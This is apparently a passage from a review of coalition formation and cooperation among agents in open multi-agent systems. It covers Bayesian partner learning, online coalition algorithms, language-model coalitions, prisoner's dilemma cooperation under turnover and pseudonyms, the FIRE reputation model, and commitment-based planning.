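In a standard decision problem, an agent would calculate the second value by assuming that it will make the best available choice next time. The carpenter cannot assume this, because an electrician may turn it down. It has to average over the coalitions that negotiation might produce, which requires forecasting how negotiations will go.

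Calculating these values exactly is impractical, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier test five approximations:

- *Myopic* agents consider only the reward from the next project.
- *MAP* (maximum a posteriori) agents treat each partner's most likely type as certain.
- *OSLA* (one-step lookahead) agents also consider how the next result would affect the project after it.
- *VPI* (value of perfect information) agents add a bonus for what they could learn about a partner.
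- The fifth method calculates the VPI bonus from OSLA's estimates.

Suppose the carpenter has learned that A is medium, so either kind of project with A is worth 400. An unfamiliar electrician, C, is good, medium or bad with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With C, a moderate project is worth 385 and an ambitious one 330, so a myopic carpenter stays with A. VPI assumes that a project with C would reveal C's type. If C is good, the carpenter could then earn 800 instead of 400. The VPI bonus is therefore 0.2 × 400 = 80, which raises the value of the ambitious project with C to 410, so the carpenter tries C.

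*A solution concept with an exploration bias for repeated stochastic coalitional games* builds a similar idea into the definition of a solution, so that agents sometimes form an unpromising coalition to learn from it.

### How well the learning methods did

In the main experiments, five or ten agents formed software companies. They knew one another's jobs but not how good the others were. Each experiment had 30 runs of 500 rounds. Agents began either with uniform beliefs or with misleading ones that assigned a probability of 0.7 to a wrong type. For agents that could negotiate at length in each round, the table shows earnings in the last 50 rounds as a share of what fully informed agents earned.

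| Method | 5 agents, uniform | 5 agents, misleading | 10 agents, uniform | 10 agents, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 50% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| MAP | 92% | 41% | 70% | 55% |
| Myopic | 28% | 35% | 62% | 58% |
| VPI with OSLA | 29% | 26% | 42% | 46% |
| OSLA | 29% | 27% | 40% | 43% |

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier recommend VPI, which did best in three of the four columns. MAP did far better with five agents and uniform beliefs, but earned less than half as much when the beliefs were misleading. With ten agents, looking one step ahead (OSLA) did worse than not looking ahead at all, which they attribute to OSLA's strong assumptions and short lookahead.

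High earnings did not require stable coalitions. With five agents, a run counted as settled if, for at least the last 50 rounds, there was no group whose members all believed they could do better together. With uniform beliefs and full negotiation, MAP settled in 27 of 30 runs and VPI in none.

Learning about their partners also helped agents with new tasks. In another test, five bandits spent 400 rounds on petty crimes, which suited gangs of two, and then 100 rounds on a train robbery, which needed three particular members. VPI agents earned the most in both phases, even when the bandits did not know which crime would come next.

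### What an agent loses when a known partner leaves

Agents find it harder to cope with a change of partners than a change of tasks. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier keep the same agents and types throughout each run and leave open environments to future work. Their carpenter example can show what would go wrong if agents joined or left.

Suppose C turns out to be good, and the carpenter earns 800 per project until C leaves. An equally good electrician, D, arrives at once. The carpenter doesn't know that D is good, so it assigns D the same probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 that it first assigned C. If it is myopic, it returns to A and earns 400. It loses 400 per project only because it doesn't know that D is as good as C.

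The VPI bonus would lead the carpenter to try D, as it did with C, but the formula does not depend on how long the new partner will stay. Trying C loses 70 now, because the ambitious project is worth 330 instead of 400. If doing so reveals C's type, it brings an expected gain of 80 on every later project while C is available. With the discount factor of 0.985 from the experiments, and assuming A remains available, those later gains are worth the following.

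| Chance that C leaves for good after each project | Value of later gains | Is trying C worth the cost of 70? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,253 | Yes |
| 10% | 625 | Yes |
| 50% | 78 | Barely |
| 60% | 52 | No |
| 100% | 0 | No |

VPI gives the same bonus of 80 in every row, so an agent using it would choose C even if C is certain to leave after one project. A version for open systems would need to multiply the gain from a good partner by the number of projects the partner is likely to stay for.

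VPI agents may also be poorly prepared to replace a partner. By the end of the ten-agent test with misleading beliefs, only 8 of the agents' 90 beliefs about one another gave the true type a probability above one half. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier observe that agents need to reduce only the uncertainty that affects their choices. Learning only this much is efficient while partners stay, but when a regular partner leaves, an agent needs to know about the others, whom it has had little reason to study.

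In the model, experience with one partner could help an agent judge another, because a belief covers the types of all the other agents jointly. For instance, a carpenter might believe that electricians from the same firm tend to be equally good. But a replacement electrician would have to be on the carpenter's list of possible partners from the start.

### Placing each newcomer at once

Some systems must assign newcomers to coalitions before there is time to learn about them. For example, a company may have to put a new employee on a team on the first day, without knowing who will be hired next. *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution* (Bullinger and Romen, 2023) studies algorithms that must place each agent as it arrives, usually permanently. When an agent arrives, the algorithm receives the values that it and the agents already present assign to each other.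 Preferences are additive, and the values may be negative.

Researchers judge such an algorithm by its *competitive ratio*, the fraction of the best possible total utility that it is guaranteed to achieve. The best possible total is what a planner who knew all the arrivals in advance could achieve. A perfect algorithm has a ratio of 1.

The *greedy* rule puts each newcomer in the coalition where it raises total utility the most, or leaves it on its own if joining any coalition would not raise the total. An adversary who chooses the agents and their order can make this rule do very badly. Suppose agents 1 and 2 arrive first and value each other at 1, so the rule pairs them. Agent 3 then arrives. Agents 1 and 3 value each other at 100, but agents 2 and 3 value each other at −100. Adding agent 3 to the pair would not raise the total, so it stays on its own. The total utility is 2, while pairing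 agents 1 and 3 would have produced 200. The adversary can make this gap arbitrarily large by replacing 100 and −100 with larger values of the same signs.

If an algorithm instead keeps agents 1 and 2 apart, the adversary can then send only agents whom nobody values, and the algorithm ends with 0 rather than 2.

Flammini and colleagues introduced this problem in 2021. As Bullinger and Romen report, they proved that no algorithm has a better ratio than the greedy rule, up to a constant factor. For n agents, its ratio is proportional to

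(1/n) × (smallest non-zero value / largest value)

ignoring signs. If ten agents have values between 1 and 100, the guarantee is of the order of a thousandth of the best total.

### What random arrival and second chances buy

Bullinger and Romen first weaken the adversary, who still chooses the values, by making the order of arrival random. The greedy rule's ratio is then proportional to 1/n², regardless of how far apart the values are.

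Their worst case shows why it is still low. Agents a and b value each other at 1. Another 49 agents have a tiny positive value with a, and a different 49 have one with b. All other pairs have a value of −1. The best outcome pairs a with b. If a arrives before b, the greedy rule pairs a with the first of its 49 possible partners to appear, unless b arrives before all of them. Agents a and b must therefore be the first two to arrive in the group of 51 made up of a, b and those 49 partners. The same applies to b and its 49 partners if b arrives first. The chance of a good outcome is 2/(51 × 50), or 1 in 1,275.

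Waiting improves the chance of pairing a and b. Suppose an algorithm leaves the first 50 arrivals unpaired and is greedy after that. If a is among those 50 and b is not, b only has to arrive before the remaining half or so of a's admirers. Counting the reverse case as well, the chance of pairing a and b rises to about 1 in 50.

When the number of agents is not known in advance, an algorithm cannot wait for exactly half of them to arrive. Bullinger and Romen's algorithm instead alternates between waiting and greedy phases, and achieves a ratio proportional to 1/n.

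The other change keeps the adversary's full power but lets the algorithm undo some decisions. When an agent arrives, the algorithm may dissolve a coalition, pair the newcomer with one of its members and leave each of the other members on its own. In the earlier example, it could break up agents 1 and 2 and pair agent 1 with agent 3. The ratio is again proportional to 1/n, at 1/((3 + 2√2)n), or about 1/(5.8n).

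The algorithm achieves this ratio using only pairs. It breaks up existing pairs only if the new one is better by a large enough factor, so that it does not keep giving up value for small improvements. Pairs are enough for a ratio of this size because agents can be paired like teams in a tournament. Ten teams can all play one another in nine rounds of five matches. If each match is a possible pair of agents, at least one round must contain at least a ninth of all the positive value, and no set of coalitions can be worth more than that total.

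For ten agents, a guarantee of 1/(5.8n) is less than 2% of the best total. Little improvement is possible for large n, because no fast algorithm, even with full information in advance, can guarantee a fraction much larger than 1/n unless P equals NP. These figures describe the worst case, so an algorithm could do much better on typical arrivals.

The guarantees also have limits. Like GPL's pair terms, additive values cannot represent a fire that needs three robots. Agents never leave in these models, and the algorithm may place them in coalitions they do not want to be in. Bullinger and Romen studied stability in 2024 and also asked when an algorithm can reach an outcome in which no agent could gain without another losing. This is always possible if no pair of agents has a value of exactly zero, but not otherwise. Cohen and Agmon (2025) instead try to maximise the utility of the worst-off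 agent, which Bullinger and Romen describe as a demanding goal.

### Language models that choose their own groups

Guo and colleagues let language models decide for themselves whom to work with, and treated the result as a hedonic game. They used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which are all models from 2024. The agents divided into groups to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each had a score between 0 and 1 for every skill. The value of a group S with k members was

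v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in the group) − 0.15 × k^1.3

and the members shared it equally. The second term is the cost of coordination.

In each round, the agents saw the current groups and said whether they wanted to move, and one of them could then move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. To check for Nash stability, the researchers asked every agent to compare its group with each alternative three times and took the majority answer. They ran 400 episodes with each of six methods.

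| Method | Episodes ending in a Nash-stable structure |
|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% |
| Ask for a preference directly | 41.8% |
| Greedy: join the group with the highest share | 52.1% |
| Ask the model to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Take a majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% |

Coalition-of-Thought is a prompt that instructs an agent to list each group's abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance, consider coordination overhead, and then state a preference.

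The same six agents were present throughout, so these results cover regrouping but not arrivals or departures. In separate tests with other fixed numbers of agents, the rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. This suggests that larger groups of agents settle less often, but the tests did not measure how an existing structure would respond to a newcomer.

Guo and colleagues fitted the 0.15 and the 1.3 to their data. When they varied these numbers, the stability rate ranged from 68.5% to 75.3%, so the main result does not depend much on them. Their theoretical prediction, that at least 35% of episodes should end in a stable structure, depends more on fitted values. It uses a factor of 0.90 estimated from their own episodes. If the factor is instead 0.38, the lower limit from their theory, the predicted minimum falls to about 14%.

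A bigger problem is that the formula gives the agents no reason to form groups. Every agent would get at least 0.51 alone, and none could get more than 0.20 in a pair. Even with no coordination cost, a pair would give each member at most 0.38, because two agents share a value barely higher than what one can produce alone. By the formula, the only Nash-stable structure has all six agents working separately, yet the groups in the main test had 2.1 members on average.

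Under the greedy rule, every agent should therefore have gone off alone and stayed alone, which would be stable every time. The reported stability rate was 52.1%, which suggests that the agents' stated preferences, used to judge stability, often did not match the formula.

The 73.2% is best read as a measure of how often the agents answered "stay". Guo and colleagues found that the stability rate rose almost exactly in line with how consistently the agents answered repeated questions, and they conclude that consistency matters more than choosing well. But this result follows partly from how they tested stability. An agent that always answered "stay" would be perfectly consistent, and six such agents would make any coalition structure count as stable, even one chosen at random.

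The new prompt may still have improved the groups' work. Answers were correct 81% of the time with Coalition-of-Thought and 72% when the agents stated a preference directly. Groups that mixed models were also more accurate than groups built from one model (68% to 76%), although groups made up only of GPT-4 or only of Claude were stable more often.

Guo and colleagues contrast their study with two from 2025 in which language models had other roles. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon used a model as a mediator that wrote compromise proposals to unite agents with different positions. Kulkarni and colleagues used one to detect alliances in the board game Diplomacy from the players' messages to each other. A similar detector might help an agent that joins a system partway through, which would need to find out which coalitions already exist before choosing one.

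## Cooperating with partners who can leave

Agents that have chosen to work together may still be tempted to leave the work to their partners. Suppose two robots with different owners are fighting the same fire. In each round, a robot can spray (cooperate) or save its suppressant (defect). If both spray, each earns R = 3, and if neither does, each earns P = 1. If only one sprays, it earns S = 0 and the other earns T = 5. Whatever its partner does, a robot earns more in that round by defecting, yet both earn more if both spray than if neither does. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it requires T > R > P > S.

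### How much turnover cooperation can survive

Robots that expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. Suppose each one sprays until its partner defects, then never sprays for that partner again. A robot that defects gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round, because it earns 1 instead of 3.

Let γ be the discount factor and q the chance that something separates the pair for good after each round, such as a falling tree that wrecks one of them. As in the earlier examples, this risk lowers the effective discount factor, here to γ(1 − q). Cooperation pays if

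γ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

provided that a robot's earnings after the separation do not depend on how it behaved before. Here the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With γ at 0.9, q can be at most 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

| Chance of separation per round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

A different rule would not raise the limit. Permanent defection is the harshest punishment a partner can impose, because a robot can always secure 1 per round by defecting.

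These figures assume that nobody knows which round will be the last. A robot that knows it is about to leave for good has no future cooperation to lose by defecting. If its partner knows too, the partner will also defect in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Forecasts of departure can therefore destroy cooperation between robots with separate owners, although they help robots that share a reward.

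### Cheating and moving on

Cheating can become the better choice if a robot can leave and find a new partner that knows nothing of its past. If new partners are available at once and always begin by cooperating, a robot that cheats earns 5 every round. With γ at 0.9, that is worth 50, compared with 30 for staying loyal. If the robot needs one round to find each new partner and earns nothing meanwhile, cheating is worth only 5/(1 − 0.9²), or about 26. A one-round delay is therefore enough to make loyalty the better choice for these agents, but a system with a steady supply of strangers may not impose even that delay.

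Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) studied how a whole community can punish a cheat that nobody can identify. Once an agent has been cheated, it defects against everyone it meets, and its victims do the same. The defections eventually reach the original cheat, and this threat can deter cheating. But the number of defectors can at most double each round. In a community of 1,000, at least nine rounds pass before half the members are defecting, and newcomers who have not heard of the betrayal delay the punishment further.

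Honest mistakes are a bigger problem, because they trigger the same punishment. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that in a large population somebody will make a mistake in almost every round. If each of 1,000 agents makes a mistake once in 100 rounds on average, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes. Forgiveness after a while helps only if mistakes are very rare relative to the size of the community.

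Another defence is to start each partnership at low stakes. Ghosh and Ray (1996) considered pairs in which either partner can leave at any time and later partners learn nothing about it. Cooperation then requires that starting again be worse than staying, for example because new partners begin with low stakes. Suppose the first round of every partnership has a tenth of the usual payoffs, so that cooperating earns 0.3 instead of 3. A robot that cheats an established partner gains 2 but loses 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 by having to spend the next round at low stakes, so it no longer benefits from cheating.

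That protection also weakens with turnover, since a robot that would have lost its partner by chance anyway loses nothing extra by cheating. The expected loss from cheating is 2.43(1 − q), which falls below 2 when q exceeds about 0.18. A longer trial period would restore the protection, but honest agents also go through the trial whenever they lose a partner through no fault of their own.

### What newcomers pay for cheap names

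On many websites, a participant with a bad reputation can register under a new name. Friedman and Resnick calculate how much this harms everyone else. In their model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each round and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A public record lists everything each name has done.

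If names are permanent, the players can all cooperate except when punishing anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But a cheat who can freely change names escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players can prevent that by making newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability D. Other pairs with clean records cooperate.

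In a large population with very few mistakes, a veteran earns 1 + αD per round on average, and a newcomer earns 1 − 2(1 − α)D in its first round. The gap between them is (2 − α)D. A veteran that cheats gains 1 now but has to return as a newcomer, unless it would have left the system anyway. Cheating therefore does not pay if

(1 − α)(2 − α)D ≥ 1

Newcomers suffer least when D is just large enough to meet this condition. The average payoff across all players is then 1 − α/(2 − α).

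| Share of players replaced each round | Chance that a veteran exploits a newcomer | Newcomer's average first-round payoff | Average payoff of all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.89 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than the one in which veterans exploit newcomers. Any equilibrium has to make an old name worth more than a new one. Letting veterans exploit newcomers does this with the least waste because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses, whereas both partners lose when they start with low stakes.

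The average loss is only about 5% when a tenth of the players change each round, but newcomers bear all of it. An agent that expects to stay for only one round would do better not to join, so distrust of newcomers keeps away some of the brief visitors an open system might otherwise attract.

An entry fee for each name could replace the dues, but the right fee differs between players. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which α is 0.1 and a fee hurts wealthy players only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to be at least 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1 and then buying a new name. A poor player expects to earn only about 10 over its whole time in the system, so it would not join.

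They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one certified name per community, and a cryptographic technique called a blind signature keeps it from learning which name belongs to whom. Players with certified names can cooperate with each other from the start and refuse to cooperate with anyone else. The scheme requires each participant to already have a single verifiable identity. A fire service can provide one for each of its robots more easily than an open network can for programs that anyone can copy.

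An agent with a permanent name can still cheat just before it leaves. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players do not know when they will leave. They also cite work by Tadelis in which agents can sell their names privately when they leave, so a good reputation keeps its value until then.

### When the freedom to leave helps

Cooperators can also leave to escape cheats. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tests whether this is enough to sustain cooperation. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the experimental design in detail and analyses the same data further.

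The participants, recruited online, played in groups of about 20. At the start, a random 20% of the possible pairs were linked. In each round, a participant either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 points, or paid nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average.

The groups differed in how easily people could change partners. In one condition the links were fixed, and in another the experimenters reshuffled them every round. In the other two conditions, the experimenters selected some of the pairs after each round, 10% in one condition and 30% in the other. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and could then form a link with them or break an existing one.

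Cooperation declined over time when links were fixed or reshuffled, and when people could review only 10% of pairs. It stayed high when they could review 30%. Participants tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators, so people who cooperated got better partners. Jordan and colleagues suggest that some people cooperated to attract new partners even when their current neighbours were defecting.

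The design helps explain why 10% was too little. Since only one member of a selected pair could act, a cooperator had a 5% chance per round of being able to drop a particular defector, compared with 15% in the faster condition. Over the four opportunities in a five-round game, these chances rise to 19% and 48%.

In this experiment, anyone considering a new link with a defector saw its last action, so defectors could not hide. The results therefore do not contradict the argument about cheating and moving on. They support letting agents change partners when information about their behaviour goes with them, but the experiment did not test what happens when agents can arrive under a new name.

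*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports experiments with 1,529 people in 90 networks, in which cooperation peaked when ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even to defectors. When ties changed too fast, defectors re-formed ties with cooperators faster than the cooperators could drop them, and the cooperators began to defect in response.

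How agents leave also matters. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma while moving around a grid, and found that mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges grew tired of being cheated. A person who moves away from one defector on a grid cannot stop another from moving in beside them. Robots that share a stretch of forest may have the same problem, even if they can choose where to work.

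### Judging an agent with little or no history

Reputation systems try to make information follow an agent from one partner to the next. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed one called FIRE for systems that have no central authority. An agent that needs a service uses FIRE to estimate how well each provider will perform, drawing on four kinds of evidence:

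- *Interaction trust* comes from its own past dealings with the provider.
- *Role-based trust* comes from rules set by its owner, such as "trust other agents from the same company".
- *Witness reputation* comes from other agents' ratings, which it finds by asking its acquaintances and following their referrals.
- *Certified reputation* comes from signed references that the provider collects from past partners and presents itself.

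Ratings run from −1 to +1. For each kind of evidence, FIRE takes a weighted average. Recent ratings count for more, and in the tests a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. FIRE also calculates how reliable each average is, from 0 to 1. With the default settings, one fresh rating has a reliability of 0.5 and two that agree have 0.75. Disagreement lowers the figure. The overall score is

(sum of W × reliability × average) / (sum of W × reliability)

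where W is the importance of each kind of evidence. By default, W is 2 for an agent's own experience and for role-based rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. References count least because a provider will show only its best ones.

Suppose an agent has dealt with a provider once and rated it −0.2, and the provider presents two fresh references of 0.9. The agent's own experience has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the references have a weight of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The overall score is (−0.2 + 0.375 × 0.9)/1.375 = 0.1, so one mildly disappointing experience cancels most of the effect of two excellent references.

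If FIRE has no evidence about a provider, it gives no score. The agent then chooses between the provider it trusts most and a randomly selected unknown one, which it assumes will be as good as the average provider it has observed. It favours whichever it expects to be better but sometimes tries the other, and it experiments less over time. For example, if the trusted provider should yield 6 and the average is 1, an agent might try the unknown provider 27% of the time early on and less than 1% of the time later. Experimenting less over time makes sense when the population is fixed, but in an open system a good provider that arrives late may get few chances to prove itself unless it brings references.

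Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with SPORAS, a centralised system that gives every newcomer the lowest possible reputation. This removes the incentive to return under a new name, but it also penalises honest newcomers. FIRE has no such protection, so a provider with a terrible record could return under a new name and be assumed by other agents to be average.

The tests did not expose this weakness, because the simulated providers never changed their names and all agents reported honestly. About half of the 100 providers were worth using, and each interaction yielded a utility between −10 and 10. By their fifth interaction, agents using FIRE gained 5.1 on average, while those using SPORAS gained 3.5. References mattered most at the beginning. With them, agents came close to 6 within eight interactions, while agents that had only their own experience and witnesses were still at 2.6 after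 ten.

FIRE still helped agents find competent providers when up to 2% of the providers or 5% of the consumers changed each round, though the agents gained less than in a fixed population. The tests do not show whether FIRE would make a self-interested provider behave well, because the providers' quality did not depend on what they stood to gain.

### Promises as part of a plan

An agent may also need to know that a partner will stay until a particular job is done. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2015), in *Social Continual Planning in Open Multiagent Systems*, build plans from *social commitments*, written

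C(x, y, s, u)

This means that agent x promises agent y that it will bring about u if s happens. For example, a fire truck that cannot reach a fire might promise to protect an excavator's depot (u) if the excavator clears the road (s).

Each agent in their method has its own goals and makes its own plan. When it needs something done that it cannot do itself, it adds an offer to its plan as if it were an ordinary action. The truck's plan might be to make the offer, drive along the cleared road and spray the fire. An ordinary planning program can produce this plan, and the truck does not need to know in advance which excavators exist or how they work. It makes the offer to any agent that wants u, starting with the promises that take the least effort to keep.

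The truck then waits for another agent to accept and clear the road. If no agent does so before a timer runs out, the truck withdraws the offer and makes a new plan, perhaps with a different promise. The method therefore works well even when helpers never arrive or when they leave before accepting.

Baldoni and colleagues assume that no agent leaves while it has an active commitment, so their approach does not cover helpers that leave before doing what they promised. A self-interested agent has most reason to leave at that point. Once the excavator has cleared the road, the truck has what it needed and could drive away without protecting the depot. The formal commitment records the truck's obligation but does not enforce it. A deposit that the truck forfeits if it leaves early could give it an incentive to stay, although somebody would have to hold the money and judge whether the truck had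 kept its commitment. Commitments in this system are visible to every agent, so breaking one could also damage the truck's reputation.

### Language models and learning agents that change partners

Recent experiments suggest that language models do not respond to the prospect of losing a partner as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language models, repeating the game worked significantly better than giving the players reputations. But the models' cooperation in repeated games did not depend on how likely another round was, although a lower chance of another round should make defecting more attractive. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares small open models with people. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated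 about equally in both cases, or more when partners changed.

These models may be cooperating out of habit instead of weighing future gains. If so, they would be good partners in a system with high turnover, but an agent could easily cheat them and leave.

The models in *CoopEval* also did the opposite of Friedman and Resnick's veterans by cooperating more with newcomers, which had no history, than with agents that had cooperated in the last round. If agents could change their names at will, an agent facing such partners could gain by doing so even after behaving well.

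Reputation has worked better when agents can also choose their partners. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents form opinions of one another, gossip and choose whom to deal with. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents with RepuNet kept cooperating, formed dense clusters and isolated those with poor reputations, while cooperation collapsed without it. However, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so an agent relying on gossip might hear little about the cheats it needs to avoid. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also uses public gossip to let self-interested agents judge one another without a central authority.

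Two other experiments let language models leave their partners but cannot show what difference this made. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played a game much like Rand and colleagues', in which each could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. The agents could add and drop links over 16 rounds. In groups that mixed four small models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 at most 37%. The instructions also had a large effect. Agents told to maximise their own wealth cooperated 89% of the time, compared with 65% for agents with neutral instructions. Every group could change its links, so there was no fixed network for comparison.

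In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), agents could likewise end a match and move to the next opponent. Two of the three models cooperated most when they played both teammates and members of a rival team. Because agents could leave in every condition, this result concerns team rivalry, not the effect of being able to leave.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning provide more direct support for partner choice. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites experiments in which selfish learners came to cooperate once they could also learn whom to play with. They adopted out-for-tat, the rule of leaving a partner that defects. The paper also explains mathematically why this can work. Rules for choosing partners change whom each kind of agent meets, and therefore which behaviour earns the most reward.

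In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learners that could identify individual opponents found it harder to establish cooperation. Cooperators had to learn separately to retaliate against each defector that chose them, while a defector only had to learn to exploit the one agent it had chosen. Learners that instead saw their opponents' past actions could respond the same way to any opponent with a similar record. In an open system, this would let them respond sensibly to an agent they had never met, provided they could see its record.
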